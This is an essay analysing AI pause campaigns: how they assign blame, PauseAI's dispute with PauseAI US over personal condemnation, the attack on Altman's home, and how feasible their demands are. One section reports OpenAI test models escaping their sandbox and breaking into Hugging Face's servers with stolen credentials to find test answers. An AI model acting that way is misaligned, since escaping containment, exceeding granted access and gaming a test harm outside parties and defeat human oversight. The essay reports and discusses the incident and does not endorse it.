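A leading company affects the others. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the field would presumably slow somewhat if a leader stopped. Executives who hurry because they fear that company would also have less reason to do so. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. If a company far behind the leaders stopped, it would probably make very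 little difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated what their models had done in security tests. But Nolan reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models, and OpenAI began training one on 28 August. The pauses were too limited to show how competitors would respond to a full halt.

Each company is responsible for how much it speeds up AI development, though none can end the danger alone. Trazzi's position in July was therefore more consistent than it looks. He could blame two men by name and still ask for an agreement that bound everyone, because a remedy can apply to more people than those blamed.

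### Villains who agree with the protesters

The sociologist James Jasper and his colleagues have studied what movements gain from having a villain. In *Character work in social movements*, Jasper, Young and Zuern (2018) call victims, villains and heroes the "essential triad" of activists' efforts to shape their own and other people's reputations. In *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, Bergstrand and Jasper (2018) sort these public characters by morality and power. Heroes are good and strong, victims are good and weak, villains are bad and strong, and minions are bad and weak. Minions are useful mainly as targets of ridicule.

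Pause campaigns could use villains to focus blame and turn fear into anger. But villains are caricatures, and AI executives fit the part badly. A villain seems most urgent when he is both powerful and secretive, whereas Amodei publishes long essays about the dangers of his own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. He also recalled that his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, which is a sympathetic reason for wanting to build AI.

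Altman responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two days after Amodei's essay, he also warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", a line protesters could quote on a placard. Bergstrand and Jasper observe that people who recognise an opponent's bravery turn him at least partly into a hero. Campaigners who praise an executive's candour may do something similar.

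Affect control theory, the older tradition that Bergstrand and Jasper compare with their own, roughly measures how odd a helpful villain seems. Researchers ask people to rate words such as "villain" and "help" for how good, how powerful and how active they are. A computer program works out how far an event would shift each rating and adds up the squares of the shifts. A villain harming a victim scored 1.4, and anything up to about 6 counts as normal. A villain helping a victim scored 12.6, which is unusual, and a hero harming a victim scored 38.8, which is beyond the range of the program's chart. These scores are for the words alone, not for AI executives, and warning people about your own product is a limited kind of help. The theory also predicts that people redescribe whoever was involved when events clash badly with their expectations.

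Amodei's critics also reinterpreted the warnings. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing. When senior Anthropic staff confirmed that they thought AI could kill everyone, the writer Cal Newport treated the admission as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a warning is seen as an advertisement or a threat, the executive gets no credit for it, and critics can cast him as a villain again.

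Campaigners rely on executives' warnings as evidence that AI is dangerous, but the warnings are poor evidence if they are only advertising. On the web page for its October walkout, Irreplaceable quoted Amodei and Altman on the need for caution, though it wants to take decisions about AI away from them. Campaigners would be more consistent if they accepted that the executives mean what they say and accused them of hypocrisy for carrying on. Marketing also cannot explain every warning. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

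Departing employees are easier to cast as heroes. Bergstrand and Jasper include converts, who begin as villains and become heroes, and they list self-sacrifice as a heroic virtue. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI.

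Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about 1 million views after 48 hours. Coxon's sacrifice can't explain the difference, because Axios reported it only after the post had spread. Lichtenberg points to the timing. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon had a more receptive audience than Leike did. Colleagues still working at Anthropic also backed him in public. Lichtenberg also warns of "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

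Coxon, the best-known accuser of the AI companies, also puts much of the blame on competition, which is awkward for anyone who wants a villain. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what people do later, when they are "under pressure to race". CTech reported that he argued preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

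### Are some laboratories better than others?

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, thinks climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust industry. He told Transformer that companies "like Exxon knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels". He complained that some people in AI safety still divided AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them were in the same race to the bottom.

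Amodei has the opposite view of his own company. He argues that a careful developer can start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its safety practices, and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims rest on his own account.

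The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real, but argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei himself admits a company doesn't have to be ahead for others to copy it.

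The comparison with Exxon holds up well as a point about motive. Oil companies and AI companies both make their money from the activity that campaigners want to restrict, so neither can judge neutrally how much of it is safe. Before Anthropic's listing, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. Amodei has given de Simone's distrust some support. Quartz summed up one of his earlier essays as the thesis that the prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because de Simone accuses oil companies of hiding a danger, while Amodei and Altman talk constantly about the dangers of AI.

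Much of this disagreement is about what "better" means. Anthropic may well have better safeguards than its competitors and still make all of them go faster. Someone who expects frontier models to arrive whatever happens will care a lot about the safeguards. De Simone wants companies to pause, so for him a more careful company is still part of the race. A drawback of his approach is that companies have one less reason to behave better if campaigners give them no credit for it.

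### Who hacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI's account of the July break-in allowed journalists to blame either the company or its models. OpenAI had been testing two models' ability to hack, with reduced guardrails. The models got out of their sandbox and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. The company said its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

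Many headlines and opening lines focused on the agents. The Californian television station KTVU headlined its report *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call* reposted a Guardian article that called the agents "the culprits" and a CNET article that said, "Yep, AI went rogue". But the Guardian article also said that the agents had worked for a whole weekend, seemingly without anyone at OpenAI noticing, and asked whether anyone should be building systems they can't control.

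Other experts blamed the company almost at once. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools told KTVU. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel said OpenAI was claiming that the model had gone rogue, "so it's not us to blame, it's the model", instead of admitting that it had "messed up" its experiment. OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the model "was asked to do something, and it did it."

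By autumn, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. Some attorneys general acted jointly, while those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana acted on their own. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list these inquiries in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* and object that much of the public language around them still describes rogue agents. Investigators who focus on how the models behaved, and not on what managers decided and how staff designed the test, may end up helping the company defend itself.

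These few articles aren't a representative sample of the coverage, but they suggest that the word "rogue" did not protect OpenAI from blame, since journalists printed the objections alongside it and officials knew whom to investigate.

The facts allow campaigners to blame both the agents and the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy he had seen from a language model in this kind of work. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But an owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog gets out and bites a neighbour, because dogs do things their owners haven't ordered. Bergstrand and Jasper observe that some villains resemble predators, powerful and threatening but unable to reason. A rogue agent can frighten people in that way, but it can't feel shame, pay damages or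 promise to stop.

Pause campaigners should be wary of allies who blame OpenAI by playing down what the agents did. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators had uncritically accepted an industry story about how powerful agents are. If that is the whole explanation, OpenAI needs to restrict its agents better. The incident supports a pause only if developers can't reliably predict or control what such models will do, so campaigners need to hold the company responsible without denying that the agents acted in ways nobody intended.

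Amodei spread the blame more widely. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His argument helps campaigners who want every developer to stop, but it also makes OpenAI's decisions look less exceptional than they may have been.

### What polls have asked

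There is better evidence that people distrust the AI industry than that they blame any particular part of it. Transformer cited Ipsos polling showing that people around the world were becoming more sceptical about whether AI companies have fair and ethical practices, but gave no percentages or sample size. Lichtenberg cited a more recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, also without a sample size, in which 64% of respondents did not think it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Those answers don't show whom respondents blame, since someone could give them while trusting Altman and Amodei completely, or while blaming a local politician.

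A more useful poll would describe the Hugging Face break-in and ask who should answer for it: OpenAI, its chief executive, the government, competition between companies, or the AI itself. It should let people say they don't know, since many of the farmers Klandermans surveyed were unsure whom to hold responsible even for their own troubles. Pollsters could also include the word "rogue" in the description for only half the respondents, to test whether it shifts blame from the company to the machine, as both Klingebiel and Nguyen's team fear.

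## Whether to condemn individuals

Campaigners who blame people at AI companies have to decide whether to say just that an executive is doing something dangerous, or to add that only a bad person would do it. PauseAI and PauseAI US disagreed about this so strongly that PauseAI publicly withdrew its support from the American group's leaders in late summer 2026.

### How the two groups fell out

Outsiders could easily mistake PauseAI Global and PauseAI US for one organisation. PauseAI Global, the international body, describes itself as a federation of local groups with a common mission, values and message. PauseAI US used the same name and branding but had its own leaders. A note near the top of PauseAI's funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described the American group as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and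 approach". One critic thought the note was far too brief, because in their view nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what PauseAI US was doing.

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, later emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". PauseAI's leaders were happy for campaigners to point out harmful actions, but they condemned attacks on character, writing, "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." They argued that such attacks conflicted with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence and vilified people it hoped to bring into discussions. They also believed that the AI safety community, meaning the researchers and funders who try to make AI less dangerous, was starting to come round to a pause, and they wanted to make that change of mind easy.

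Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had been blunt about members of that community. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, and explained in a post that he thought companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called his post "grade A cope", as she recounts in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry” in FOOM Magazine*. She gave her reasoning in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Liron Shapira, a PauseAI US volunteer who hosts the podcast Doom Debates: "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." In the same interview she called another Anthropic employee one of the most egocentric people ever.

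Elmore did not soften her position after the split. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she reminded listeners that her organisation's full name was PauseAI US and that other countries had other PauseAIs. She has also written a post about infighting, with a title borrowed from Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, in which tiny rebel groups hate one another at least as much as they hate the Romans. In the title, she says that two such groups should not "just get along". On X she wrote that there was no right way to deliver her criticism because people at the AI companies did not want to hear that they were doing wrong.

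By then PauseAI US was spending less time confronting companies. Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington because the group now concentrated on helping constituents talk to their elected representatives. Its volunteers were lobbying much as PauseAI's do, and both groups wanted an international treaty. The quarrel was largely about what Elmore said in public about particular people.

### What condemnation might achieve

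Elmore's argument is simple. Most of us would think badly of an engineer who took a well-paid job helping to run a chemical plant that he thought might poison a whole city. Carlsmith put the stakes much higher than a city. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for FOOM, had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's anguished explanation, but Elmore's one-word reply made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He found her bluntness clarifying even for people who disagree with her.

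Some campaigners want to make the work disreputable. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry extends the condemnation to anyone who funds AI companies, lobbies for them or defends them on social media. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of very skilled researchers. If they would lose their friends' respect by joining, some might refuse, as some people refuse to work for tobacco companies. This is plausible, but its advocates have not shown that stigma has kept many researchers out. The salaries are also very high, and researchers whose friends disapprove can make new friends at work.

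People who favour condemnation also say that politeness has been tried and hasn't worked. Safety researchers have been on friendly terms with developers for about a decade, and some took jobs at the companies to influence them from within. Developers kept building more capable models anyway. But we can't tell from this what would have happened if the researchers had been hostile from the start. They might have slowed the companies down, or left the same models in the hands of people who cared less about the danger.

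One reader summarised Elmore's remaining reasons: we are in an emergency, an angry confrontation may start to change someone's mind, and public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. The claim about recruits fits Social Change Lab's finding that people who felt angry were more willing to act. But Elmore's posts may mostly attract people who were already angry, and a count of new members would not show how many others she had put off.

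Shapira credits Elmore with shifting the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. When she led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023, few people were calling for a pause. Shapira says that by September 2026 members of Congress were publicly sharing worries that would once have made them look like freaks. But Elmore herself says the final trigger for this change was Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which was harsh about what the companies were doing and fairly gentle about the people who worked at Anthropic.

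### What it might cost

PauseAI hopes to win over people inside the AI companies, and the employees who appealed to the American government in July already seem persuadable. Safety researchers at those companies can publish results that campaigners show to politicians, and they can resign in public, as Coxon did. They have less reason to help a movement whose leaders call them sellouts.

Researchers have less reason to change sides if they expect the movement to put them on trial. Elmore has called for "AI Nuremberg trials", after the tribunal that tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946. She anticipates the objection that building superintelligence breaks no existing law and points out that the Nazi defendants said something similar. Some critics heard this as a call for violence because the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced 12 men to death. Her defenders replied that civilised countries hold trials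 instead of taking revenge, and that the existing law on reckless endangerment might already cover what AI companies do. They are right that calling for a trial is very different from calling for violence. But the comparison is a poor way to persuade researchers to change sides, because it suggests that they will be punished however soon they leave.

Harsh words can also put off people outside the industry. A member of PauseAI's British branch recalled hesitating to join because PauseAI seemed to approve of Elmore's hostility. Elmore herself told Shapira that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on the dangers of AI, behaves in ways that "alienate and damage the reputation of the cause", and presumably her own conduct can also drive people away.

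PauseAI has not won every ally it wants by being courteous, either. Fournes has written that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a position in the middle ground. On this account, Bengio keeps his distance because of the call for a pause, not because of insults, so more courtesy would not change that.

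Another difficulty is that nobody can see other people's motives. Someone might join Anthropic for the money, for the status, or because they believe that a careful company should be at the front. Elmore suspects that many people who own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic are, at some level, hoping that their company wins. She may be right about some of them, but it would be very hard to check. One AI safety advocate complained that she had berated him for a post he had meant as a joke. Another reader replied that it hadn't looked like a joke to him either. Campaigners can avoid this problem by criticizing what people did. They can reasonably tell Carlsmith that he was wrong to join Anthropic even if they don't know why he joined.

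PauseAI also objects to personal attacks on moral grounds. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says the group rejects them because they are unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals. Martin Luther King set a precedent for treating this restraint as part of nonviolence when he wrote that a nonviolent resister tries to defeat the forces of evil, not the people who happen to be doing the evil.

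Several of PauseAI's sympathisers thought this went too far. An insult is not violence, and people have to judge one another's characters to decide whom to trust. If an executive has broken four promises and makes a fifth, a campaigner who says "don't believe him" is making a sensible judgement about his character. In its published list of values, PauseAI asks members to be friendly and reasonable and "extra careful to not look crazy". This is a more ordinary reason for restraint, and members can accept it without believing that harsh words are a form of violence.

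Some people who followed the dispute suggested a compromise: organisations would publicise what companies and executives have done, and leave verdicts on character to individuals. PauseAI could, for example, publish the promise it accuses Google DeepMind of breaking next to an account of what the company did. Readers could then decide whether to trust the company's chief executive. An organisation can check whether someone broke a promise, but it can't know what all its members think of that person. When it issues a verdict, members tend to repeat it as the party line.

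The compromise would work well for ordinary volunteers but not for leaders. Elmore was posting in her own name when she called Carlsmith a sellout, but most people who have heard of her have done so because she runs PauseAI US. So she would have to hold back on her personal account too, which for her would amount to accepting PauseAI's rule.

### The disarmers' quarrels

Splits like this are common. In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*, Benford (1993) sorted activists' arguments into three kinds. Activists disagreed about who or what was to blame, about what to do, and about how to present the problem so that people would join. He called the last kind "frame resonance disputes". Activists in such a dispute may want the same policy and still fight bitterly over whether a slogan will frighten people away.

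The PauseAI dispute is mainly of that kind, since both groups want a treaty. They also disagree somewhat about blame. PauseAI's leaders refuse to "make humans the problem", while Elmore thinks some people are a large part of the problem. Because PauseAI regards personal attacks as wrong in themselves, evidence that such attacks bring in recruits would not settle the dispute.

Before PauseAI fell out with Elmore over rhetoric, it had already lost activists who wanted to go further in their protests. Morgan describes how Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. They went on to found Stop AI.

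Benford found that such disputes used up the disarmament movement's energy and drove some activists away, but also made factions more cohesive and encouraged groups to specialise. Similar harms and benefits are easy to imagine here. American volunteers had to work out which PauseAI they belonged to, and one asked publicly how people in the United States should now direct their efforts. Donors may have been confused too, when PauseAI badly needed money. Some observers suspected that PauseAI was distancing itself from Elmore partly to reassure funders. A letter about ethics can reassure funders whether or not its writers intend it to, so that effect is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

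The possible benefit is a clearer division of labour. A confrontational group can say what a conciliatory group cannot, and the conciliatory group can then talk to the people stung by the criticism. This can work even if the groups dislike each other, as long as other people can tell them apart.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument about personal attacks took place a few months after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, between 3am and 4am on 10 April 2026. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. These allegations date from his arrest, before any court had tested them.

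Reporters soon asked about his links to campaign groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and set out what the group knew about the suspect. He had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

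Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Stop AI condemned the violence too, and that both groups denied he had ever been a member. PauseAI's account of his messages is specific enough for investigators to check against the server's records, but PauseAI has an obvious interest in what they find.

People who discuss the attack often conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that campaigners' rhetoric caused the attack, that the attack harmed the movement, and that the movement's opponents exploited it.

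Fear of AI may have played a part. Transformer reported that Moreno-Gama had written posts earlier in the year about death, destiny and the existential risk from AI. But these posts don't show that anyone's rhetoric caused the attack. Many thousands of people have read similar warnings without hurting anybody, and a person who is already thinking about violence may go looking for a cause. The condemnation of individuals is harder still to blame, because the group whose server he joined was the one that disapproves of attacking people's characters.

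Even if every campaigner spoke courteously about AI companies, someone who believes that a few of them are about to kill his family might still decide that violence is justified. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make this less likely, because the alternative to an organised movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That hope is reasonable, but the suspect had spent two years on the server of such a group, so access to one is not always enough.

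It is also uncertain whether the attack harmed the movement. It brought unwelcome questions, but the San Francisco march in July was larger than the one in March. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 per week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The attack evidently did not stop PauseAI from growing, but two enormous news stories came in between, and the movement might have grown faster without the firebombing. Sign-up counts also would not show whether a congressional aide or a nervous donor had stopped answering emails.

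The third claim has the most direct support. PauseAI said that a few online commentators had called the suspect a "PauseAI activist" and that others had used the attack to portray the whole AI safety movement as dangerous. If its account of his 34 messages is accurate, "activist" was a large exaggeration. PauseAI did not name the commentators or show how many people they reached. Some of them may also have been sincerely worried about violence, so it would be unfair to treat everyone who asked about the movement's language as an opportunist.

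### What experiments say about radicals

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protests. Participants read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, in which activists did things like block highways or vandalise property. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people who read about extreme protests supported the movement less. In five, they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. They saw the extreme protests as immoral and no longer identified with the people taking part.

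Despite that result, radical tactics by one faction can increase support for a moderate faction in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. The description of the moderate faction stayed the same while the description of the other faction varied. When the other faction used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical tactics produced this positive radical flank effect, but a radical agenda did not.

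The two papers are compatible, because an extreme group can make itself unpopular while making more moderate groups in its movement look sensible. The benefit to moderate groups is probably small outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab had pollsters question 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the disruption, so other news that week may have contributed to the rise.

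None of this research tested whether Elmore's harsh language helps PauseAI. The radicals in the studies broke things, blocked roads or hurt people, whereas Elmore calls people names. Harsh language is not really a tactic in the sense that Simpson and his colleagues meant, and it isn't an agenda either. Onlookers might find an insult much less shocking than a smashed window, in which case it would do little harm to the speaker and make the moderates look no better. The experiments also measured what the general public thought, but the argument between PauseAI and Elmore is largely about researchers at AI companies, who may react very differently when they are the ones being insulted.

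Pull the Plug's protests are closer to what the experiments covered. Its members have interrupted an AI conference in London and unfurled a banner at an industry dinner where an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking. One member's outburst at the conference drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. Likes come mostly from people who enjoyed the video, so they don't measure whether the outburst lost the movement support among everyone else. These disruptions were also mild compared with blocking a highway.

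The April attack was far more extreme than either, but it doesn't fit the radical flank experiments well, because participants in those experiments read about two clearly separate factions. After the attack, some commentators placed the suspect inside PauseAI, which would give people a reason to reject the moderates instead of making the moderates look better by comparison. PauseAI has a milder form of the same problem with Elmore. If her language makes other campaigners look reasonable, PauseAI can benefit only among people who know she doesn't speak for it, and her group is still called PauseAI US.

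## What the campaigns demand, and whether it can be won

PauseAI and PauseAI US disagree about how to talk about people who work on AI, but both want a treaty. Other campaigners want a promise from chief executives, a law from Congress, or just the safety report that a company had agreed to publish. Some of these demands are much easier to win than others.

### Four tests of a demand

Campaigners can ask four questions about a demand: does it name somebody who could agree to it, does that person have the power to grant it, could an outsider check that they had done so, and are there smaller wins that would show volunteers progress in their first year? Seattle's moratorium on data centres did well on all four. Residents wrote to the city council, which had the power to adopt a moratorium. Anyone could look up the council's decision, and even delaying one building would have been progress.

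A demand can pass every test and still be too small to make anyone safer. Two studies provide some evidence that what a group demands affects its chances of success. Both included groups that failed, which Benford had complained were missing from research on framing.

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson examined 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether opponents came to accept each group as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither, six won gains without acceptance, and five won acceptance without gains. Only one of the 16 groups that sought to remove or replace their opponents won new gains, compared with about two-thirds of the rest. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and argued that a group's organisation and tactics mattered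 less than Gamson had thought, and that political or economic crises often decided when groups won.

A six-month pause would leave AI companies in place. A permanent ban on more capable models is closer to what Gamson's 16 groups wanted, because investors value OpenAI and Anthropic largely for models they haven't built yet.

In a study published in 2000, Daniel Cress and David Snow examined 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. The organisations had sought things like a seat on a city task force, office space, an end to police harassment, and more shelter. Those that could say clearly what was wrong, who was responsible and what should be done generally won more. An organisation also had to be stable enough to keep going, and the tactics that worked depended on how sympathetic the city was. The sample was small, and the researchers who judged the clarity of each group's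 message also knew what it had won. The groups were also asking for things that a city government could easily provide, whereas no single official can provide a worldwide pause.

### Six demands

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but it was addressed to no particular company and did not explain how to verify the pause.

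No major developer stopped in response to the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, supported regulation but not a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company a few months later. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. One answer is that a pause then would have been useful practice for a later one, because developers would now know how to stop together.

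PauseAI's proposal is much more detailed. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) asked every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would prohibit training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors could visit data centres, track chips and monitor energy use. Many models have overtaken GPT-4 since then, and a shorter description on PauseAI's website now refers to "the most powerful general AI systems" instead.

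Requiring every state to sign gives each one a veto. PauseAI also wanted individual countries to pause immediately, especially the United States, or even just California. That would be a partial win, but PauseAI says in the same proposal that no country can be expected to hold back for long while others carry on.

PauseAI asked for far less in its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind. Google had signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it assessed its models' risks and whether outsiders, such as governments, took part. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a first short safety document about three weeks later. PauseAI said this broke the commitments and protested outside the company's London office that June. Sixty British parliamentarians then signed a letter asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to honour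 the commitments. They also asked the company to set a timetable for publishing safety reports and to say which outside bodies had tested each model.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had published the document before the protest, so campaigners can't claim the publication as a victory, but they had persuaded 60 politicians to sign a complaint that anyone could verify by checking the dates.

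In March 2026, Stop the AI Race asked the chief executive of every major developer to commit publicly to a pause "if every other lab does the same" (SFist, 2026). By July, Financial Express was quoting a more careful version, in which each would pause if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same." Neither version specifies how long the pause should last or what would end it.

Irreplaceable gives only vague conditions for ending its freeze. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that organisers of the October walkout wanted new AI development to stop until the public had more say over the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. They did not say how large the share should be or who would decide when the public had enough say.

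The target of the demands also varied by city. In San Francisco, protesters wanted Congress to act, KQED reported. The Denver organiser interviewed in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, and called for action from everyone from the governor to the city council. In Boston, the president of a teachers' union asked for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Local demands give groups something they might win, but a school that bought fewer screens would not affect the training of frontier models.

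Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they planned to introduce legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

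The definition of superintelligence would cause trouble. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would expect the term to mean something well beyond human ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the permanent ban might cover a product already on sale.

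The table compares the six demands.

| Demand | Who could say yes | Do they have the power? | How to check | Partial wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | "All AI labs", or governments if they refuse | Each lab controls only its own training | The letter gives no method | A pause by one lab | No major developer paused |
| PauseAI's treaty | All UN members | Yes, if all of them sign | Inspections, chip tracking, energy monitoring | A national pause | No treaty |
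| Google DeepMind's broken promises, 2025 | Hassabis | Yes | Compare the dates of releases and reports | One report on time | Google denied breaking its commitments |
| Stop the AI Race's conditional pause | The head of every major developer | Each can promise, but the pause needs everyone | Easy for the promise, hard for the pause | One executive's promise | A hesitant "I think so" from Hassabis |
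| Irreplaceable's freeze | Congress, and local officials in some cities | Congress does, within the United States | Hard, since the conditions for ending it are vague | A state moratorium, limits on data centres | No national freeze |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Congress and the president | Yes, within the United States | A federal regulator, once it exists | A new regulator without a pause | The sponsors have announced a bill, but it is not law |

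The Google DeepMind campaign does best on the tests and is the only one that did not ask for a pause. Campaigners could treat it as practice, or use it to show that voluntary promises need enforcement. But a developer can publish every report on time and still build more capable models at any speed.

Small wins can also replace the larger demand. Common Dreams reported that on the day of the Sanders announcement, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. A politician who wanted to look concerned could support those guidelines and do nothing more.

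### The conditional pause as a game

Stop the AI Race's demand is unusual because each executive can agree to it without having to stop alone. To see why that matters, suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers below are one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

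A shared pause is the best outcome because it is the safest. As in the "Moloch" example, a company that pauses alone does worst.

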